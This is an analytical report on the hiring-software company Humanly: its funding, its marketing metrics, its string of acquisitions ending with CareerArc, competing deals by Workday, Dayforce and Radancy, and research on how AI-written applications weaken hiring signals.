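Humanly says SEEK Investments led the Series B. The other investors included Drive Capital, Zeal Capital Partners and MassMutual Catalyst Fund. GeekWire reported earlier rounds of $800,000, $4.2 million and $12 million in headlines on its *Humanly* page. Together with a $7 million round that Humanly announced in 2025, these add up to $24 million, the total Humanly gave at the time. The Series B brings the total to $49 million, about $3 million short of the reported $52 million. The difference may have come from small investments that Humanly never announced.

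Kumar told GeekWire in April that revenue had grown 3.9 times in seven months, but Humanly hasn't disclosed the starting figure. The increase may include revenue from the companies it bought in 2025. Its staff grew from 36 to about 50 between the two rounds, and some of the new employees probably came from those companies. Even if the revenue growth is real, it may not be a good measure of how well the original product sells.

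The figure of more than 120 customers dates from April, while the May release referred to "hundreds of employers". Humanly may have started counting customers of the companies it bought, or counting each franchise owner as an employer.

### What counts as an interview

GeekWire reported that Humanly conducts around 9,000 interviews a day, or around 270,000 over 30 days. Humanly says it "engages" more than 250,000 candidates a month, which presumably includes people who exchange a few messages and then stop replying. If each interview were a full AI interview, nearly everyone who got a first message would have to complete one. Even with only 22 working days a month, the total would be 198,000 interviews, or about 79 percent of the people Humanly engages.

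More likely, Humanly counts a short screening chat as an interview. This fits Kumar's statement to the University of Washington, which says the company handles 9,000 job seekers a day but doesn't mention interviews.

The total of more than five million interviews is even harder to interpret. When Humanly launched the video interviewer in July 2025, it had already analysed more than four million "interview interactions", so most of the total can't be video interviews with AI. Some may have been conducted by people, since SAP's *Recruiting Automation and Interview Intelligence* lists an older Humanly product that analysed conversations between applicants and human interviewers. HR Tech Edge's *Humanly Supercharges Its Conversational AI to Speed High-Volume Hiring* also describes training data from both human-led and automated interviews.

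Humanly also seems to update its figures rarely. It gave the same figures, 250,000 a month and five million in total, when it announced the $7 million round in 2025. At 9,000 a day, it would have added more than 1.2 million interviews between the start of 2026 and the May release. "More than five million" would still be true, but if the monthly figure is also current, revenue almost quadrupled while the number of candidates barely changed.

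### Faster hiring and better retention

According to the release, customers hire "up to 8×" faster. "Up to" means that at least one customer did this well, and the typical result could be much lower. Some of Humanly's advertisements use "8x" without "up to". The company does not identify the customer or explain when it starts counting the days. Its other published results vary widely.

| Published result | What it measures | Speed-up |
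|---|---|---|
| 44 days cut to 5 | Time to hire, customers unnamed | 8.8 times |
| 80 percent less time | Time to hire, customers unnamed | 5 times |
| 5 days saved | DK Security's time to hire | Unknown without the starting time |
| 5 days cut to 5 hours | Mutual of Omaha's screening | 24 times, for screening only |
| Eight times as many a day | Trinity Health's interviews | Not a measure of hiring time |

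The "8×" may come from the first result. The fourth shows how a large improvement in one stage can mean a much smaller improvement in the whole process. If hiring someone took 30 days, including five for screening, cutting the screening to five hours would leave about 25 days, making hiring only 1.2 times as fast.

Humanly's claim that recruiters save more than 20 hours a week also seems to come from its better cases. HomeTeam Pest Defense, one of its featured customers, reports saving 752 hours a week in total and four hours per manager, which would imply that about 188 managers use the software. Four hours is still a useful saving for a manager who also runs a branch.

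Humanly claims "up to 82%" better retention after 90 days in its own announcement of the funding, but not in the press release. It doesn't give the earlier retention rate. Retention can't exceed 100 percent, so an 82 percent improvement is possible only where fewer than 55 percent of new hires used to stay 90 days.

An example from Sprockets, which Humanly later bought, shows how such percentages work. In Sprockets' *How Smarter Hiring Drives Revenue and Growth* (2024), an employer reduced its 90-day turnover from 69 to 53 percent, so retention rose from 31 to 47 percent. An advertiser could call this increase of 16 percentage points a 52 percent improvement, although the employer still lost more than half of its new staff within three months.

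The 82 percent claim also lacks a comparison with similar employers that did not use the software. Companies often buy a hiring tool after an unusually bad year, and turnover may then fall even without the tool. People also quit less when jobs are scarce, and GeekWire described the April 2026 job market as difficult, with more applicants for fewer openings.

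## Humanly's earlier purchases and its rivals' deals

Humanly built its own chatbot and AI interviewer but bought most of its tools for finding candidates and keeping new employees. It was already trying to combine several companies' products when it bought CareerArc, so its record with those products is the best guide to what CareerArc's customers can expect.

### Teamable and the candidate database

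Humanly (2024) announced the purchase of Teamable on 28 May 2024. Teamable sold a candidate database (which recruiters call a CRM) and sourcing tools that look for suitable people who have not applied. Humanly's products mostly dealt with people who had applied. With Teamable, a recruiter could find the runner-up for last year's job, ask whether she was still interested and keep in touch until another job opened.

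Teamable was formerly TopFunnel, a recruiting start-up that changed its name after buying the original Teamable, which specialised in hiring through staff referrals. CareerArc's posts from employees' profiles use a similar idea. But Humanly did not mention referrals when it summarised Teamable's products in its announcement, so Teamable may have had no referral tool left for CareerArc to build on.

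According to WorkTech's *Humanly Acquires Teamable*, Teamable's customers would be able to use Humanly's scheduling, text messages and chatbot from 20 June, about three weeks after the announcement. By 2026 Humanly listed talent pools and follow-up messages as functions of its own platform. Humanly has probably absorbed Teamable more fully than any later purchase, because it has had the most time to do so and because Teamable's chief executive, Matthew Raymond, joined Humanly as vice president of product.

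GeekWire reported that Humanly would have just under 50 employees after the deal, but it had only 36 around the time of its $7 million funding round in May 2025. About a quarter of the combined staff had gone within a year, though it is unclear who left or why.

Teamable also suited a different kind of customer from the restaurant chains Humanly now pursues. In 2024 Humanly was targeting companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, and Kumar told WorkTech that it was growing in fields such as accounting and finance. Recruiters can search online profiles for accountants by qualifications and past employers, but many good cooks don't have one.

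### Three purchases for hourly hiring

Humanly next moved firmly towards hourly work by buying Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork together. PrivSource's *Humanly Acquires Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork to Build End-to-End AI Hiring Platform* (2025) dates the deal to 14 October 2025.

Sprockets, of Charleston, South Carolina, was the broadest of the three. AJ Richichi founded it in 2017 as Sentio, and it raised $10 million in 2022, according to Hypepotamus' *Humanly Acquires Sprockets to Build AI Hiring Platform*. McDonald's, Chick-fil-A and Taco Bell restaurants used its software. The acquisition gave Humanly tools to find and screen hourly workers and an app for managers who hire between other tasks.

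Qualifi, from Indianapolis, added phone screening. A recruiter records the questions once, and hundreds of applicants can answer them by phone at the same time, without appointments. This is simpler than a conversation with an AI interviewer, because everyone hears the same recording. It also works for applicants who have a phone but don't want to appear on video.

HourWork, a Boston company, kept in touch with people after they started work. Sprockets had bought it 14 months earlier, in August 2024. In its notice, Sprockets (2024) told HourWork's customers to email a named employee to find out how to continue their service. In a post a year later, Sprockets described the two products as one platform that could text new employees after 14, 30 and 90 days and survey them about the job. Two headings in that post still contain the words "FPO for now", a designer's note for placeholder text,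 so the list of features may be a draft.

Humanly gave customers of all three companies a clearer promise that their prices and contracts would stay the same and that users would keep their current tools, WorkTech reported. Kumar also said, "We're not changing existing experiences." The report gives no end date for either promise, so customers could not tell how long their prices would stay the same.

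Hypepotamus reported that the full Sprockets team would stay, while GeekWire reported that Humanly was hiring "some" staff from the three companies. Both could be right if the people who left came from Qualifi. Richichi and Qualifi's chief executive, Darrian Mikell, praised the deal publicly and discussed it with Kumar on a podcast, but the announcements gave neither of them a job title at Humanly, whereas Teamable's had given Raymond one.

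Workday, a much larger software company, had completed its purchase of Humanly's rival Paradox less than two weeks earlier. Richichi told Hypepotamus that he and Kumar had begun talking seriously the year before, which suggests that Humanly's deal did not begin as a response to Workday's, though Workday's purchase may have added urgency.

### Anthill and messages to frontline staff

Humanly bought Anthill in spring 2026, the week after announcing its Series B, according to GeekWire. Muriel Clauson Closs, Young-Jae Kim and Laura Silvester had founded the Chicago company in 2020 and raised about $10 million. Anthill's software handles messages and feedback and automates routine tasks for managers. It works in 75 languages and had reached tens of thousands of workers.

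Humanly bought Anthill about half a year after HourWork, and the two products overlap heavily. Both text hourly employees and survey them about their jobs. Anthill offers more for managers, and its language support would help a restaurant where half the kitchen speaks Spanish or Vietnamese. Humanly may have bought it because it was a good product at a low price, but it will eventually have to choose one of the two or pay to maintain both.

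Humanly did not announce jobs for Anthill's founders. Clauson Closs, Anthill's chief executive, said in the announcement that the two companies' combined service could "begin at hiring and continue well beyond day one". Her remark describes a plan for the product but does not indicate whether she would stay to carry it out.

### Which products Humanly has merged

| Company | What it added | Position in 2026 | Its chief executive |
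|---|---|---|---|
| Teamable | Candidate database and sourcing | Humanly lists similar functions as its own | Raymond became vice president of product |
| Sprockets | Hiring tools for hourly jobs, manager app | Keeps its name, with an optional link to Humanly | Richichi, new role not announced |
| Qualifi | Phone screening | Humanly offers phone interviews; Qualifi still has its own directory entry | Mikell, new role not announced |
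| HourWork | Contact after hiring | Part of Sprockets | Richichi, who ran both |
| Anthill | Messages and feedback | Separate at the time of purchase | Clauson Closs, new role not announced |

Sprockets is the clearest evidence that the merging is incomplete. By May 2026 it was moving customers to a redesigned product, still under the Sprockets name, and told them that their jobs and candidates would carry over automatically. The move changed an existing experience despite Kumar's promise, though apparently with little disruption.

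Sprockets' *Humanly Integration*, a help guide that was online in June 2026, describes Humanly as a separate system. A customer using both must check that the link is active, decide which job and candidate data to copy across, and supply any passwords or permissions the link needs. The guide is too general to show how well the link works. Eight months after the purchase, the Tucson manager could still have needed two linked systems from the same supplier.

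The two systems also do some of the same work. Sprockets lets a manager post jobs, move candidates between stages, book interviews and send offers, which covers most of what an ATS does. Humanly also sells an ATS. The two may share software, but if they don't, Humanly's engineers have to make many improvements twice.

Humanly may have put a Sprockets executive in charge of its technology. The Org's *Bill West*, an entry on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists West as chief technology officer of Sprockets and interim chief technology officer of Humanly. Such entries easily go out of date. If this one is accurate, having one person responsible for both systems should make them easier to merge, but because the Humanly post is interim, someone else may have to finish the work.

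Phone screening has moved further into Humanly's platform. The Series B announcement that HR Tech Feed reprinted in May 2026 listed phone, chat and video as ways for candidates to interact with the platform. SHRM's directory entry *Qualifi* still described a separate product in July, although suppliers often don't update their entries. Humanly may have rebuilt phone interviews with its own AI and left the older Qualifi product running for existing customers.

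### The case for combining the tools

The best argument for a roll-up in hiring is that data is more useful in one place. Humanly made this argument when it bought Teamable, saying that separate tools leave recruiters with fragmented data. WorkTech also said in 2025 that AI works better with centralised, high-quality data.

Suppose Humanly interviews the cook and gives her a high score, and HourWork's messages later show that she quit after five weeks. If the two systems can match her records, Humanly can use the result to check its scoring. It could then show whether people with high scores stay longer, which is evidence its interview scores currently lack.

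This works only with a lot of hires. If a restaurant hires 20 people a year, ten with high scores and ten with low ones, and about half stay for 90 days, chance alone would typically move the difference in retention between the groups by about 22 percentage points. The restaurant couldn't tell a real difference of ten points from chance. A chain with 200 such restaurants would have 2,000 people in each group, and chance would typically move the difference by less than two points. But the chain would have to hire enough low scorers to make the comparison, even though it may have bought the software to avoid hiring them.

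Software trained on retention data can also favour applicants who resemble the existing staff. Sprockets planned a score that would rank applicants by their similarity to a customer's best employees. If most of those employees are young men, the software could favour traits common among young men that have nothing to do with cooking.

The other argument is that customers want fewer suppliers. According to WRKdefined's summary of the podcast, Kumar said this demand drove the 2025 purchases. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the demand is easy to believe. A chain with one supplier at least knows whom to call if an interview booking fails to reach the ATS, while two suppliers may blame each other.

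A chain that buys everything from Humanly also becomes more dependent on it. It can't easily replace a poor screening tool if the same contract covers its candidate database and its messages to staff. Humanly could then raise prices with less risk of losing the customer, which is one reason investors like roll-ups. The promises of unchanged prices cover existing contracts and may not help customers when they add another product.

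### WorkTech's doubt and the following year

In 2025, WorkTech liked Humanly's strategy but worried about whether its team could carry it out. It called the three purchases "a bold undertaking for a relatively small team" and judged that Humanly's leaders were still proving themselves at scale. They had to combine three companies' products while keeping customers' trust, complying with the law and raising money. WorkTech expected the next 12 months to show whether they could.

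A year later, Humanly had done well with investors and reported strong sales, but it had not finished merging the products. It raised its Series B in the first half of 2026, as it had told WorkTech it would, and its published customer count rose from over 100 to more than 120. In October 2025, it promised to share more "in the coming months" about how the new products would fit together. The Sprockets guide suggests that, by June 2026, the link between the products was optional for at least some customers.

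The sales figures are weak evidence that the integration succeeded. The 3.9-fold growth that Kumar reported to GeekWire started around September 2025, just before the three purchases, so it probably includes the acquired companies' existing revenue. Kumar had already said in October that revenue had tripled in 2025, so Humanly's original business was probably growing too.

Humanly's staff numbers make the doubt more serious. It had just over 50 employees after the 2025 purchases, about 50 in April 2026 and 50 in October, even though it had bought Anthill in between. Counting HourWork as part of Sprockets, they now look after the products of six companies: Humanly, Teamable, Sprockets, Qualifi, Anthill and CareerArc. That is eight to ten people for each company's products, including sales, support and management as well as engineering, depending on whether the 50 includes the staff coming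 from CareerArc.

How much work this takes will depend on how Humanly connects the products. Linking every pair of six systems directly would take 15 connections. Humanly would need only five if it kept one shared record of each job and candidate and connected every other system to it. The shared record is harder to build at first because the six companies have probably stored the same information differently. For example, a cook who applies to two restaurants may count as one candidate in one system and two in another.

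CareerArc may be easier to add than the others. Its posts and maps need only a list of open jobs, so Humanly could link them to its chat software without rebuilding much. The full benefit would take more work. To tell a restaurant which post led to a cook who stayed for a year, Humanly would have to track the cook from the click through the interview and the first year on the job, across at least three of the products it has bought or built.

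WorkTech's 12 months ended almost exactly when Humanly bought CareerArc. A more cautious company might have finished with Sprockets first, but Humanly evidently judged that it would gain more from adding another product and more customers than from waiting. A roll-up can make money for some time by selling separate products to the same employers, but customers who bought several products expecting one system lose out.

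### Workday, Dayforce and Radancy

Humanly's rivals have also been buying companies. Two of its main competitors for large employers' business sell human resources suites, which are sets of connected programs for running a workforce. These can include programs for employee records, payroll, working hours and recruitment.

| Buyer and company bought | Date | Price | Customers of the company bought | Customers of the buyer |
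|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, Paradox | Agreed August 2025, completed October 2025 | $1 billion | Nearly 1,000 | More than 11,500 |
| Dayforce, Ribbon | Agreed October 2026 | Undisclosed | Hundreds | Thousands |
| Radancy, myInterview | September 2025 | No published figure | About 170 | Large enterprises |
| Humanly, CareerArc | October 2026 | Undisclosed | More than 300 hiring teams | More than 120 |

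Humanly is the only buyer in the table that may have had fewer customers than the company it bought. Commercially, the other buyers mainly wanted a product they could sell to their many existing customers.

Workday's purchase of Paradox was the most important of these deals for Humanly, because Paradox competes directly with Humanly's original product. Paradox makes software that chats with applicants, answers their questions and books interviews, mainly for frontline jobs. Workday (2025) announced the agreement on 21 August 2025, and the deal closed on 1 October. Paradox (2025) reported nearly 1,000 clients in February 2025, including Chipotle and 7-Eleven.

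GeekWire put the price at $1 billion, or roughly $1 million per client. That is still a third less than the $1.5 billion at which investors valued Paradox in 2021, according to People Matters' *Workday to acquire Paradox in a 'trajectory-changing' deal*. Investors paid unusually high prices for software companies in 2021, so the fall does not mean Paradox was failing. But it suggests that even the leader in chat software for hourly hiring could not count on growing into its old valuation as an independent company, which is discouraging for its smaller competitors.

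Workday (2026) reported in February 2026 that it had more than 11,500 customers, over 7,000 of which used its core finance or personnel software. By then it was also selling Paradox's ATS. If only 5 percent of those core customers bought Paradox's products, that would be 350 customers, almost three times Humanly's published total. Some of them will already have been Paradox clients, so the number of new clients would be smaller.

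Workday also has an integration problem. It already sold an applicant tracking system, Workday Recruiting, and had agreed in 2024 to buy HiredScore, whose AI helps employers screen applicants. Customers may reasonably wonder which of Workday's two applicant tracking systems to choose. Humanly is therefore not alone in owning overlapping products, but Workday has far more money and staff to sort them out.

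Dayforce announced on 23 October 2026, nine days after Stan's report on CareerArc, that it had agreed to buy Ribbon. Ribbon, a Toronto company, makes an AI interviewer that speaks with applicants and writes its questions and scoring rules from the job description. Dayforce (2026) says Ribbon's interviewer has completed more than one million interviews. Humanly claims five times as many, but its total seems to include short chats, so the two figures may not be comparable.

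Ribbon also shows how quickly a competitor can become an acquisition target for a suite vendor. *Dayforce to acquire Ribbon AI to bolster AI recruitment capabilities* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Arsham Ghahramani and Dave Vu founded the company in 2022 and that it raised $8.2 million in early 2025. Humanly had raised three times as much by the end of that year. The cost of building an AI interviewer was evidently too low to keep new companies out.

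Dayforce plans to build Ribbon into its own recruiting software after the purchase closes, but neither company gave a date. About 90 percent of Ribbon's customers use its recommended settings, which should make the integration easier because Dayforce can offer most employers nearly the same product. A restaurant chain that already pays its cooks through Dayforce might then be able to start using AI interviews without choosing a new supplier.

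Radancy, a recruitment marketing company, did the reverse of Humanly's deal when it bought the interview software company myInterview. PrivSource's *Radancy Acquires myInterview to Expand AI Recruiting Capabilities* (2025) dates the deal to 9 September 2025. It added video interviews, AI screening and scheduling. Radancy had earlier bought Brazen, which runs online hiring events, and Ascendify, another recruiting company, so it too was building a platform by buying smaller companies.

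Radancy's history helps explain the purchase. It used to earn most of its revenue from creative services and now earns most of it from software, according to Brandon Hall Group's *Radancy Enhances Platform with MyInterview Acquisition and Teams Integration*. Software for attracting and interviewing candidates can serve many more clients at once than human designers can. CareerArc had made the same change on a smaller scale when it automated the writing of posts.

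The two deals lead to similar products from opposite directions. Aptitude Research's *Radancy's Acquisition of myInterview* argues that candidate databases, scheduling and interviews are no longer separate categories of software. If so, a company selling only social posts and maps would have found it increasingly hard to compete with Radancy, which could offer employers advertising and interviews together. CareerArc, with 13 employees, was too small to build its own AI interviewer, so joining a company that had one was sensible.

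Radancy had an easier task than Humanly after its myInterview deal, because it could offer myInterview's software to large employers that already trusted it with their recruitment marketing. Humanly has to persuade CareerArc's customers, who bought a tool that handles no private data, to let the same supplier question and score their applicants.

### Competing with the suites

A suite's biggest advantage is the data it collects after the cook is hired. If the chain runs its payroll through Dayforce, Dayforce can see when she started, how many hours she worked and when she was last paid. Humanly lists an ATS, a candidate database and its AI recruiter and interviewer as the parts of its platform, but no payroll. Humanly has to get the same information by connecting to another company's system, or infer it from whether she still answers messages. This weakens the argument that Humanly's purchases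 give it uniquely useful data, because a suite with its own AI interviewer could compare interview scores with retention more easily.

Suite makers also control systems that Humanly relies on. Humanly has long sold through partnerships, and SAP, another maker of personnel software, lists one of Humanly's products for customers. But SAP has since bought SmartRecruiters, a recruiting software company, according to Constellation Research's *Workday buys Paradox to build out its recruiting suite, delivers strong Q2*. A partner that owns a competing product has less reason to recommend Humanly's. It could also improve connections to its own product before connections to Humanly's.

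Suite vendors have so far shown little sign of intending to shut outsiders out. Workday has bought Pipedream, whose software connects AI agents to business applications through more than 3,000 ready-made connectors. Workday's customers use many other companies' programs and would object if it blocked them. A more likely problem for Humanly is that its connection will work adequately, but the suite's own interviewer will work slightly better and cost little extra.

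Humanly can offer independence from any one suite. According to SHRM's *Humanly (humanly.io)*, an employer can use Humanly's software as an ATS or alongside the one it already has. This matters for franchises, because 200 restaurants of the same brand may belong to 40 owners, each with a different payroll supplier, and the brand may have no power to make them all buy Workday. Humanly could give every owner the same screening questions and interview, and Sprockets already knows how to sell to franchises.

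CareerArc strengthens that offer because its posts can reach people who have never heard of the job, whereas Paradox and Ribbon mainly help employers deal with candidates they have already attracted or stored in a database. CareerArc also connects to more than 80 applicant tracking systems, which suits Humanly because it has to work with whatever the employer already owns. Humanly therefore has its best chance with franchise groups and other employers that use a mix of systems. At a chain that runs everything on one suite, Humanly would have to be clearly better than the built-in tools at attracting or choosing workers, and it has not yet published evidence that it can be.

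## Why buy a company that brings in more applicants

Humanly tells employers that they already have too many applicants. In Humanly's announcement of its 2025 purchases, Kumar said that employers "are being flooded with applicants driven by AI-enabled applying". In April 2026 he told GeekWire that AI application tools turn virtually every opening into high-volume hiring. Humanly also says that employers overlook most of these applicants. If so, the cheapest way to find another good cook is to look harder at the existing applications. Yet six months after Kumar's comments to GeekWire, Humanly bought CareerArc, which sells employers a way to attract more applicants.

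Stan writes that "the consolidation logic is volume", since a quarter of surveyed employers said rising application numbers were slowing their screening. The rise in applications is a good reason for a screening company to grow, but it doesn't explain why the company would buy a business that brings in more of them.

### How many applications employers get

The longest series of figures comes from the Institute of Student Employers, a British body that has collected them since 1991. Its members received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3, 86 in 2022/3 and 140 in each of the next two years. The jump to 140 followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which fits the idea that AI made applying easier. But the average had already more than doubled before that jump, and it stayed at 140 for a second year while AI tools kept improving.

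*The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports that applications per graduate hire rose by more than half at 23 percent of employers in 2025 and fell at 21 percent. Retail, consumer goods and tourism received the most, at 290 per job, though these are graduate jobs, not shift work. Tyler also reports an average increase of 14 percent for the year, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 140 applications in both years unless different employers responded each time.

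According to ISE, the 2026 survey covered more than 1.7 million applications for 31,577 hires and work placements, or about 54 for each. The totals in Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025) give about 58 for 2025. Both figures are far below 140, probably because they include apprentices and placements. ISE describes applications in 2026 as a record, but these totals show no further rise per hire.

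AI is only one of four causes on Tyler's list. The others are a weak job market, candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, and employers who have dropped academic requirements to widen access. The job market probably matters a lot. In HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years*, Martin Birchall of High Fliers Research blames three years of reduced hiring, which left graduates from several years competing for the same jobs. In the United States, unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

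Surveys find that many job seekers use AI, but its use is least common among the people Humanly's customers mostly hire. *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*, an early 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, found that 92 percent of people with graduate degrees used AI in their job search, compared with 60 percent of high-school graduates. "Use" can mean anything from checking spelling to automatically sending out dozens of applications, and the definition matters. In a survey of American college applicants, for example, 30 percent used AI to help with their essays, but only 6 percent of all applicants surveyed had it produce a final draft.

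### What a tailored application used to prove

Large numbers of applications are harder to handle now that the good ones no longer stand out. They used to, partly because a good application took work. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained that doing a task can signal ability if the task is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose a tailored letter raises a programmer's chance of winning a $150 job by four percentage points, which makes the letter worth $6 to her. If she understands the job, she can write it in five minutes, or perhaps $3 worth of her time. Someone who first has to work out what the job involves might need 20 minutes, or $12 worth, and won't bother. Even a badly written letter is therefore a sign that the applicant probably understands the job. Once a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, both people send one, and the employer can't tell them apart by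 their letters.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short remote jobs. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. From the site's click records, they measured effort as the time between a worker's first look at a job and her application.

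To measure the signal, they had a language model rate each application against the job post on nine points, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. Five points concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood the task. The other four covered qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. If an application was nearly identical to another by the same person, they set its tailoring scores to zero. On a small sample, the model's ratings differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' ratings differed from each other.

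Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation more tailored than average had the same advantage as a bid $26 lower, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, because workers who tailored their applications more tended to put more effort into them, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful work. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, more tailoring was associated with less effort.

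| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the sample per month | About 1,440 | About 1,380 |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of an application | 89 words | 111 words |
| Median time spent on an application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

Applicants were writing longer letters in less time, and employers had to choose quickly. Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

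The study's best-known numbers come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then removed the written applications so that employers could see only bids and public information such as ratings. Employers then hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Ratings and work history explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so they were a poor substitute for the applications. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when competition shifted to price. Average wages fell by 5 percent.

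Employers in the simulation came out very slightly ahead, because lower wages made up for worse hires. A restaurant that sets its cooks' pay before anyone applies would not get that saving. But few cooks write cover letters, so a restaurant had less of this kind of information to lose. The nearest equivalent to a cover letter may be coming in on a quiet afternoon to ask for work, which takes more effort than pressing a button on a phone.

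### What later work found

Another study of the same website supports the main finding but gives less reason to expect worse hiring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines more than five million applications from 2023, before and after Freelancer.com launched its AI tool that April. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the study compares those with and without access. Using it raised the tailoring of letters by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had written the least tailored letters gained most.

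The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer then weakened by 52 percent. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site, whose link to replies strengthened by 22 percent. That helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

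But Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed or what they earned. This doesn't refute Galdin and Silbert, since workers used the tool for only 16.8 percent of letters and the data cover five months after its launch. Employers could also have hired the same number of people but chosen worse ones, though if their choices had become much worse, workers should have completed fewer jobs. The loss of information looks well established, but the damage to hiring is still mostly a prediction. Both studies cover a single website for remote freelance work.

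The model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* shows that AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes about applicants, depending on whether it improves experts' applications more than other people's. Readers may also penalise AI-written applications. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that essays improved after ChatGPT's release, but applicants who submitted AI-written ones were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who didn't.

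Recruiters are responding with their own AI. Those interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a loop in which applicants use AI to get past filters and recruiters then feel they need AI to filter those applicants out. Axios (2026) reported that about 49 percent of hiring managers think AI in hiring has improved candidate quality, though this measures their impressions rather than how new hires performed.

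The loop is good for Humanly's sales, because an employer that can't trust written applications has a reason to buy interviews. But it could make interviews unreliable too. Tyler says that candidates increasingly script their answers in video interviews or get AI help with them, and that some employers have cut back on such interviews as a result. Humanly's product can therefore replace the lost signal only as long as applicants find it harder to fake than a letter.

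### Three possible reasons for the deal

The following explanations are inferences from the companies' products, prices and earlier statements.

Humanly may have bought CareerArc to get more candidates. It now offers to charge per candidate or per hire, and has promised customers "a reliable flow of qualified candidates". According to the University of Washington Information School, Kumar says Humanly has reached 3.5 percent of the American labour force, so most people who could fill its customers' jobs are still unknown to it. More candidates could also improve the product. Kumar told GeekWire in 2025 that Humanly's matching gets better as more candidates pass through it.

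Extra applicants alone are a weak reason to buy CareerArc. If a tenth of the 4.2 million clicks that CareerArc counted in 2025 became applications, they would bring 420,000 applicants a year, and Humanly already deals with about three million. The new applicants would also have applied to CareerArc's customers, not to Humanly, which has said that it takes candidates from companies that opt in. CareerArc's software could be more useful than its existing traffic. When a restaurant chain pays per hire, Humanly has to find the cooks at its own expense, and posts from the chain's own pages cost much less than adverts.

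CareerArc's customers are probably the bigger attraction. CareerArc has more than 300, and Humanly has more than 120. If one in ten of CareerArc's customers bought a Humanly product, Humanly would gain about 30 customers, increasing its customer count by a quarter. Selling CareerArc's products to Humanly's customers would bring in little. If 12 of them took CareerArc's Growth plan, they would pay about $120,000 a year in total.

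In 2025, Humanly invited customers of the three companies it had bought to try the rest of its platform, WorkTech reported. CareerArc's customers may be especially good prospects for the same offer, because an employer whose job posts succeed has more applications to read. But these customers would first have to trust Humanly with their applicants' data.

The flood of applications may also have made CareerArc cheaper. Tyler notes that recruitment teams struggle to justify spending on attracting people when application numbers are already high, and CareerArc said that its customers' budgets tightened in 2025. When employers have plenty of applicants, a company that helps attract more is worth less and one that screens them is worth more. This would reverse if workers became scarce again, so owning both products would protect Humanly against a change in the job market, whether or not it bought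 CareerArc for that reason.

A third possibility is that some employers are short of applicants even when the national total is high. Someone in Ohio can apply for a remote coding job or a graduate scheme in another city, but she can't commute to a restaurant job in Tucson. A chain with 200 restaurants could receive 20,000 applications a year, an average of 100 each, while its Tucson restaurant receives only six. Most of the evidence of a flood of applications comes from graduate schemes and remote work, where distance matters least.

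Kumar's statement about the flood also mentions high turnover, so a restaurant may need new applicants every few weeks. The local explanation also fits CareerArc's products best, since the job map points people to nearby openings and employees' posts reach some people who live near the restaurant. Neither company appears to have published application numbers by location, which would show how common such shortages are.

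CareerArc's customer list is the most convincing motive for buying the company, because it would be valuable even if Humanly never combined the products. Local shortages of applicants are the better reason for employers to keep paying for CareerArc's posts.

### What 14,000 clicks would cost a recruiter

Suppose a tenth of the average CareerArc customer's 14,000 clicks a year become applications and a recruiter spends 15 minutes on each.

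- 14,000 clicks × 10 percent = 1,400 applications
- 1,400 applications × 15 minutes = 350 hours

That is nearly nine weeks of full-time work, and almost half of the 770 hours a year that CareerArc says it saves the average customer on posting. The rate of one in ten is a generous assumption. At one in 20, the recruiter would need 175 hours.

Now suppose Humanly's software interviews all 1,400 people and the recruiter reads only the top fifth. She reviews 280 applications in 70 hours and saves 280 hours. At $40 an hour, that saves the employer $11,200, or $8 per applicant. Humanly has advertised AI interviews at $3 to $30 each, so the employer would come out ahead only if it paid less than $8 per interview. A few knockout questions before the interview would reduce the cost by ruling out applicants who can't work on Fridays, for example.

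When Humanly charges per interview, it earns more from every extra applicant, including unsuitable ones. With CareerArc, it can sell an employer posts that bring in more applicants to screen, and then sell the interviews that reduce that work.

Faster screening doesn't guarantee better hires. If ability and scores both follow a bell curve and the employer hires the person with the top score, that person's expected ability is *r* × *m* standard deviations above the average. The correlation between scores and ability is *r*, which ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. How far the best of a group stands above the average, in standard deviations, is *m*, which depends only on the size of the group.

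| Applicants | *m* |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

Going from six applicants to 12 improves the expected quality of the hire by 29 percent, but going from 100 to 200 improves it by less than 10 percent. Social posts therefore help restaurants with few applicants most, while AI interviews save the most time at restaurants with hundreds.

Once an employer has many applicants, scoring them accurately matters more than attracting more of them. An employer with more applicants can end up with a worse hire than one with fewer if its score is less accurate. Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability before ChatGPT, when the average job had 29 applicants. By the formula, an increase to 63 applicants would offset a fall in the correlation to 0.48, but not a larger fall.

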